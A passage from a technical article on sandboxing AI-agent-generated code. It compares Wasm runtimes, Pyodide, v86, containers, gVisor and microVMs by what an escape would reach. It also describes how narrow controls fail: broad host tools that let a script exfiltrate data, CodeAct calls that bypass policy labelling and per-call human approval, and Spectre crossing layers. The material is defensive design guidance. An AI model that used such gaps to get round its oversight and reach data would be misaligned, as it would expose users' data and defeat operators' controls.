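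| Linux in v86 | runs if 32-bit packages are available | runs if the proxy allows it | runs slowly, as 32-bit |

The first task is the sales summary, now with a bar chart:

```python
import pandas as pd
sales = pd.read_csv("/data/sales.csv")
totals = sales.groupby("region")["amount"].sum()
totals.plot.bar().figure.savefig("/out/totals.png")
```

In a plain WASI build, the first line raises `ModuleNotFoundError`. Copying the files from a Linux wheel into the guest's library folder only changes the error to an `ImportError`, because pandas cannot load its compiled parts. In Boomslang, all four lines run, and the chart appears in the output directory.

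Pyodide runs the script too, if the application has loaded both pandas and Matplotlib. With pandas alone, the first three lines succeed and the last one fails, because pandas uses Matplotlib to draw. The chart is in Pyodide's in-memory file system, so the application has to copy it out before ending the process. In MicroPython or Monty, the model's code can add up the regions in a loop and write the chart as SVG, a text format for drawings, because a bar chart needs only a few rectangles and labels.

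The second script uses the `requests` library to get today's exchange rate over an encrypted connection. In a plain WASI build, the call fails with an error that the SSL module is unavailable. CPython's developers have left out OpenSSL, the library behind that module, because Wasm cannot guarantee that cryptographic code takes the same time whatever the secret key is. So adding socket support alone will not make this script work.

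The host can provide an exchange-rate function instead. In Boomslang, the script passes the function's name and a text argument to `call`, which raises a `RuntimeError` if the developer has not registered that name. Boomslang's Java version also lets a script wait for several requests at once without threads, because the requests run in the Java program.

In Pyodide, `requests` can work because urllib3, the library it uses, has been able to send requests through JavaScript since version 2.2.0, according to urllib3's *Pyodide, Emscripten, and PyScript*. JavaScript's `fetch` returns before the reply arrives, but `requests.get` has to wait for it. On a server, waiting normally requires stack switching, a newer feature that pauses the Python code while JavaScript continues. An operator should check that the chosen version of Node.js or Deno supports stack switching.

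According to Pyodide's documentation, scripts have little or no control over certificates, timeouts and proxies for these requests. A script that needs a private certificate for an internal service may therefore fail even when network access is allowed. Scripts that send several requests at once often use `asyncio.run()`, which Chatham lists as incompatible because JavaScript already controls the event loop. The model can usually replace it with `await`. The ordinary PostgreSQL driver needs a raw socket, so it will normally fail.

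In v86, the script runs unchanged if the proxy allows access to the exchange-rate service. If the proxy blocks it, the script gets a connection error that looks like an ordinary network fault, and the agent may waste several attempts retrying unless the host reports that the service is blocked.

The last task is to download a repository, compile its C extension and run its tests through a shell script. CPython for WASI, Boomslang and Pyodide all stop with an `OSError` as soon as the script tries to start `git`. Rewriting the script to avoid `git` would not help much, because the guest has no compiler or shell either.

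The host could download the repository and copy it into Pyodide. Tests for pure Python code may then run with `pytest` inside the interpreter, although Pydantic found that add-ons such as `pytest-timeout` do not work there. A C extension needs a wheel built outside Pyodide. According to Chatham, building one works best on Linux, is experimental on macOS and does not work on Windows. The build also runs the repository's build scripts, so an untrusted repository needs another sandbox for that step.

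v86 can run the whole job, since Alpine supplies Git, a shell and a compiler. But tests that expect a 64-bit processor will fail, and slow emulation can push others past their time limits. The agent may then try to repair code that works correctly on the production server. If the project targets 64-bit Linux, a container or microVM will give more reliable test results.

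## Choosing a boundary and combining several

Containers and microVMs can run more programs than a Wasm guest, but they also fail in different ways. A developer can compare the options by assuming the script is hostile and asking what an attacker would have to break and what access they would then have.

### What an attacker breaks and what they get

Suppose the sales script contains a working exploit for one of Wasmtime's compiler flaws. If Wasmtime runs inside the application's server process, that exploit alone lets the attacker read the database password and other customers' records from the same memory, and use any connection the process already has open.

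If Wasmtime runs in a separate worker process with its own user account, the same exploit gives the attacker control of a process that holds no password. They can open any file the account can open, but to get further they need a carelessly granted permission or a flaw in the operating system's kernel.

A script in an ordinary container can send requests straight to the host's kernel, with no Wasm layer in between. The kernel accepts several hundred kinds of request, whereas a WASI guest can only call a few dozen host functions. Shah (2026), in *What Is an Agent Execution Sandbox?*, warns that a single flaw can therefore compromise the host, and recommends microVMs or substitute kernels for code that agents write. With gVisor, an attacker must break the substitute kernel and then get past the restrictions on gVisor's own process. An attacker who takes full control of a microVM's guest kernel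 controls only that virtual machine, and to get out of it still needs a flaw in the processor or in the hypervisor, the software that keeps virtual machines apart.

| Boundary | Trusted code | What runs share | What an escape reaches | Suitable tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wasm in the application's process | runtime, host functions | process memory, kernel | the application's secrets and all users' data | small calculations for one user, no secrets in the process |
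| Wasm in its own process | runtime, host functions; behind them, the kernel | kernel | the worker's memory and files | summaries of tables, short tool scripts |
| Container | kernel, container software | kernel | often the whole machine | builds and tests of code the company already trusts |
| gVisor | gVisor; behind it, the host kernel | host kernel, mostly out of direct reach | gVisor's restricted process | ordinary Linux programs from untrusted users |
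| microVM | hypervisor and its virtual devices | hypervisor, processor | the hypervisor's process or the machine | coding agents, hostile code from many customers |

An attacker doesn't need to escape if the secrets are already inside, as they could be in Terrarium's container. A microVM with a database password in it would have the same problem.

### Wasm inside a restricted process

The company's server could handle the sales request like this:

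1. The application copies the table into a new directory and starts a worker process under a separate account. The worker has no network access, no copied environment variables and a memory cap.
2. The worker runs CPython in Wasmtime, with that directory as a read-only preopen, and passes it the model's script.
3. When the script opens the table, Wasmtime checks the path and the kernel then checks the account's permissions.
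4. The script prints its totals. The application reads them as untrusted text, ends the worker and deletes the directory.

The separate account limits the damage from a symbolic-link flaw in Wasmtime, and a panic stops only this worker. Wasm also helps protect the kernel, because a script that has not escaped cannot make arbitrary system calls and so cannot reach most kernel flaws.

Running the worker in a container limits how much of the disk and the network it can access. The container still shares the host's kernel, so an attacker who has escaped from Wasm and has a kernel exploit can get past both the account and the container.

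### Wasm inside a microVM

Microsoft's Hyperlight is a library that lets an application start very small virtual machines. According to Microsoft's *Hyperlight Wasm*, each machine has only a block of memory and a processor, without the operating system and virtual devices, such as disks and network cards, that an ordinary virtual machine has. *Hyperlight Wasm* describes a version that includes Wasmtime, so programs written for WASI can run in these machines without an operating system.

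Microsoft's documentation confirms that the two boundaries are nested. An attacker who escapes from Wasm reaches the virtual machine's memory, which also holds Wasmtime and the script's data, but must still escape from the virtual machine to reach the host. A compiler flaw in Wasmtime would therefore first expose the virtual machine's memory, not the host's.

The developer compiles the Wasm module before loading it, so the runtime inside the virtual machine never generates code. A fixed Python interpreter needs to be compiled only once. If the agent supplies modules, the compiler has to run on hostile input outside the virtual machine, and that step needs its own limits.

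Microsoft uses this design for agents in a feature called CodeAct. The model gets one tool, `execute_code`, and writes a program for it:

```python
totals = {}
for row in call_tool("read_sales"):
    region = row["region"]
    totals[region] = totals.get(region, 0) + row["amount"]
print(totals)
```

The loop runs in the Python guest, inside Wasm, inside the virtual machine, but `call_tool` calls a tool outside all three. Microsoft's *CodeAct in Agent Framework* (2026) explains that the tool runs in the application's process, with whatever access that process has, and Hyperlight passes the result back into the sandbox. The guest has no file or network access unless the developer allows it. Microsoft's *Hyperlight CodeAct* describes a read-only `/input` folder and a writable `/output` folder for tasks that need files.

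In April 2026, Microsoft promised a fresh virtual machine for every call. By 12 November, the package was reusing the sandbox and restoring a saved snapshot before each new run (Microsoft, *agent-framework-hyperlight*, 2026). Restoring is faster, but separation between runs now depends on the restore resetting all state. An application with many customers should give each one a separate sandbox.

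The November version also stops guest code after 30 seconds by default and limits each call's output to 20 files and 20 MiB in total. Neither the time limit nor a cancellation can interrupt a tool that is running in the host.

All of this software is too new to have much of a track record. Hyperlight's developers called the Wasm version experimental and not production-grade in September 2025. A year later, Hyperlight (2026) still labelled the Wasm backend for its Python package alpha, and Microsoft labels the agent package beta. Hermit, a small kernel that developers build together with a single program, has a similar prototype for running Wasm in a lightweight virtual machine, but it supports only part of WASI preview 1.

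### When both layers have the same weakness

Nesting helps most when the layers depend on different code. A bug in Cranelift is unlikely to coincide with one in the hypervisor, so an attacker needs two separate exploits at the same time. Some weaknesses, though, affect both layers.

Host functions are the clearest example of a risk that a stronger boundary doesn't remove, because a script inside a microVM can exploit a confused deputy such as `read_table(name)` just as easily. The sandbox's list of permitted web addresses doesn't apply to host tools, so the script can still send the table's rows to an outside server through a broad `fetch` tool. Microsoft therefore recommends narrow tools, such as one that performs exactly the operation the model needs.

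CodeAct can also weaken existing controls. FIDES, a Microsoft system that labels data and enforces policies on an agent's tool calls, does not cover calls made from inside generated code. Human approval has a similar limit, because the user approves the whole program rather than each call in it. Microsoft therefore advises developers to keep tools outside the sandbox if they send email or spend money, so that the model has to request each call separately.

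An attacker who takes over the process through V8 may get past both V8's memory protection and Deno's permissions, so 
these may not work as two separate layers around Pyodide. Containers on one machine all depend on its kernel, even when nested. Spectre attacks can also cross layers, because the layers share a processor.

In *Sandboxing and AI*, the security engineer akingscote (2026) prefers nested layers, with gVisor inside a Kubernetes cluster and monitoring throughout. For environments that test models' hacking skills, akingscote thinks an organization has to build its own defences, but expects an off-the-shelf sandbox to be enough for many local coding agents. Few companies that want a sales summary could run the larger system, and a layer that nobody updates or monitors may add little.

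### Do missing libraries drive developers away?

Compatibility is a common explanation for the preference for heavier sandboxes. Blaxel, which sells a heavier kind of sandbox, says in *Remote Code Execution Sandboxes* that an agent that has to run `pip install`, call `bash` or start Python subprocesses can't use Wasm. This is right about plain WASI, which has no way to start another program, but too broad for Wasm in general. Pyodide installs many packages, and v86 runs a whole Linux system with a shell.

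Coding agents do need such things all the time. *The Sandbox as an Agent Primitive* (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026) lists cloning a repository, installing dependencies, running tests and starting a development server as typical steps. The foundation's OpenSandbox project supports Docker and Kubernetes. Compatibility is a convincing reason to start with a container or virtual machine for these tasks.

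Missing libraries are a weaker explanation than sandbox escapes for why projects have left Wasm. Hugging Face removed smolagents' Wasm executor, and n8n replaced Pyodide with ordinary Python, after researchers had reported escapes. n8n's change also gave users native packages, which may have made it more attractive, but n8n presented the new runner as the fix in its advisory. Grist's developers responded to an escape from their sandbox by moving Pyodide to Deno, which kept the same interpreter and libraries. It is hard to find a documented case of a project abandoning a working Wasm sandbox only because a library was missing.

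Other suppliers give security as the reason for a stronger boundary. Red Hat (2026) lists AI-generated code and clusters with several customers as uses for Kata Containers, which run each container in a lightweight virtual machine. An administrator turns this on by changing one field, and developers keep using the same interface. Ordinary containers could already run the libraries, so library support is not a reason for the choice.

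Compatibility can also be a reason to choose Wasm. Grist offered Pyodide to people whose machines could not run gVisor. Hyperlight needs access to a hypervisor, which a company renting a virtual server may not have, because the server would have to support nested virtual machines. An ordinary Wasm runtime does not need a hypervisor.

### What current products use

The products differ mainly in the kind of work they are designed for. InfoQ's *Docker Cloud Sandboxes Provide a Consistent Sandbox Abstraction across Laptop and Cloud* (2026) reports that Docker's hosted service for coding agents uses microVMs. Google Cloud's *Code execution in Cloud Run* describes sandboxes that run untrusted code in any language and are isolated from the rest of the customer's container. Each sandbox starts inside a running service, which saves the time needed to create a new service.

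The agent program Moltis chooses a boundary by strength. On a Mac, its automatic setting tries a virtual machine first and then Podman, a container program, according to Moltis' *Sandbox Backends*. Users can select Wasmtime instead. Another option only clears environment variables and sets resource limits, which would do little against a hostile command.

Willison's external sandboxes let the user change the boundary without changing the agent. Besides the v86 version, there are prototypes that use Apple Containers and QEMU, a program that emulates or runs virtual machines. The agents Claude Code, Codex and Pi can send their commands to any of the three. Willison also explains that a sandbox is better than asking the user to approve every command, because people tire of the questions and begin to approve everything.

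| Product | Boundary | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Docker Cloud Sandboxes | microVM | coding agents |
| Red Hat build of Agent Sandbox | container, or Kata Containers | agent workloads on shared clusters |
| Google Cloud Run sandboxes | sandbox inside the customer's container | commands and untrusted code in any language |
| Microsoft CodeAct | Wasm in a Hyperlight microVM | short Python programs that call many tools |
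| Cloudflare Dynamic Workers | V8 isolate | short JavaScript programs |
| Akamai Agent Sandbox | Wasm | agent-written code next to a hosted agent |

### The case for many small runs

Akamai, which runs a worldwide network of servers, launched its Agent Sandbox in October 2026. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *Akamai launches AI inference & agent sandbox tools* that the agent runs on Akamai Functions while the code it writes runs separately in Wasm, with limits on computing time, memory, outgoing connections and system access. The sandbox is an open-source component of Spin, a framework that uses Wasmtime. Because the agent and its code run on the same service, developers do not have to operate separate virtual machines.

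Akamai's *Build Serverless Functions with Zero Cold Starts* describes that service as multi-tenant, meaning many customers share it. Lagonsin mentions no second boundary behind the Wasm, so a customer with valuable data should ask Akamai whether there is one and how quickly the company installs Wasmtime's security releases. Akamai is well placed to install them quickly because Crichton, who led the repairs in April, works there.

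Cloudflare's *Sandboxing AI agents, 100x faster* argues for running small programs in V8 isolates, which are separate JavaScript environments inside one process. A one-off program usually starts on the same machine as the program that requested it, and often in the same thread. Cloudflare says it can load a separate sandbox for each of a million requests per second. It acknowledges that Python loads and runs more slowly in isolates, so the agent should write JavaScript. Blaxel points out that Cloudflare also acknowledges that isolates have a more complex attack surface than hardware virtual machines.

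Cloudflare promotes isolates, the lightest boundary, but does not expect them to replace everything. It also sells containers, a heavier boundary, for other work. Cloudflare (2026) announced on 30 September that its containers for agents now start six times faster, and it lets the agent choose the software image and machine size for each one.

Start-up time matters when runs are short and frequent. Microsoft (2024) reported start-up times of under 0.03 milliseconds for a Wasmtime sandbox, 1 to 2 milliseconds for Hyperlight and over 120 milliseconds for an optimized ordinary virtual machine. For 1,000 calculations run one after another, each in a new sandbox, start-up would total under 0.03 seconds with Wasmtime, 1 to 2 seconds with Hyperlight and over two minutes with the virtual machine. Loading Python takes extra time in all three. Someone running a ten-minute test suite will not notice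 any of these delays.

In Microsoft's CodeAct benchmark, an agent had to total the orders of eight users, which took dozens of tool calls. Generating one program to make the calls, instead of making them separately, cut the time from 27.81 to 13.23 seconds and the tokens from 6,890 to 2,489. These figures come from a single run, and the saving comes from calling the model fewer times, so another fast sandbox would probably have done about as well. They show why developers want to run small programs in the middle of an agent's work, but a boundary that took several seconds to start would cancel much of the time saved.

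### How to choose

A developer can work through the choice in this order:

1. **Look at the task.** If the script has to start programs, compile code or run a repository's tests, use gVisor or a microVM. A container may be enough for code that the company would run on its own machines anyway. If the script only calculates, reads a few files and calls a few tools, try Wasm with the packages it needs.
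2. **List what an escape would reach.** Run Wasm inside the application's process only if that process holds nothing that its user may not see, as in a personal tool without stored passwords. Otherwise, put the sandbox in a separate process with its own account. With Pyodide, do this in every case.
3. **Count the users and ask whether they trust each other.** For one company's staff, a new restricted process for each run is a reasonable minimum. For strangers whose data must stay apart, put a microVM or gVisor around each customer's runs, with or without Wasm inside.
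4. **Ask who chooses the machine code.** If the agent or its users can supply Wasm modules or compiled packages, they can aim at compiler flaws directly. Add the heavier boundary even if the calculation is small.
5. **Check the host functions last, whatever the boundary is.** Give each one the current user's permissions, a time limit and a fixed destination.

There is also the option of running the code in the user's browser, as NVIDIA proposes, which saves the company the computing cost.

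The right boundary for the sales agent depends on who uses it. A company that runs it for its own staff can use CPython or Pyodide in a restricted process, with one narrow function for access to the sales table. If the company sells the agent to a thousand other businesses, one kernel flaw could expose all of their tables, so each customer should get its own microVM. If the agent later starts to install packages and run tests, the company can move those jobs to a microVM and leave the short summaries in Wasm.
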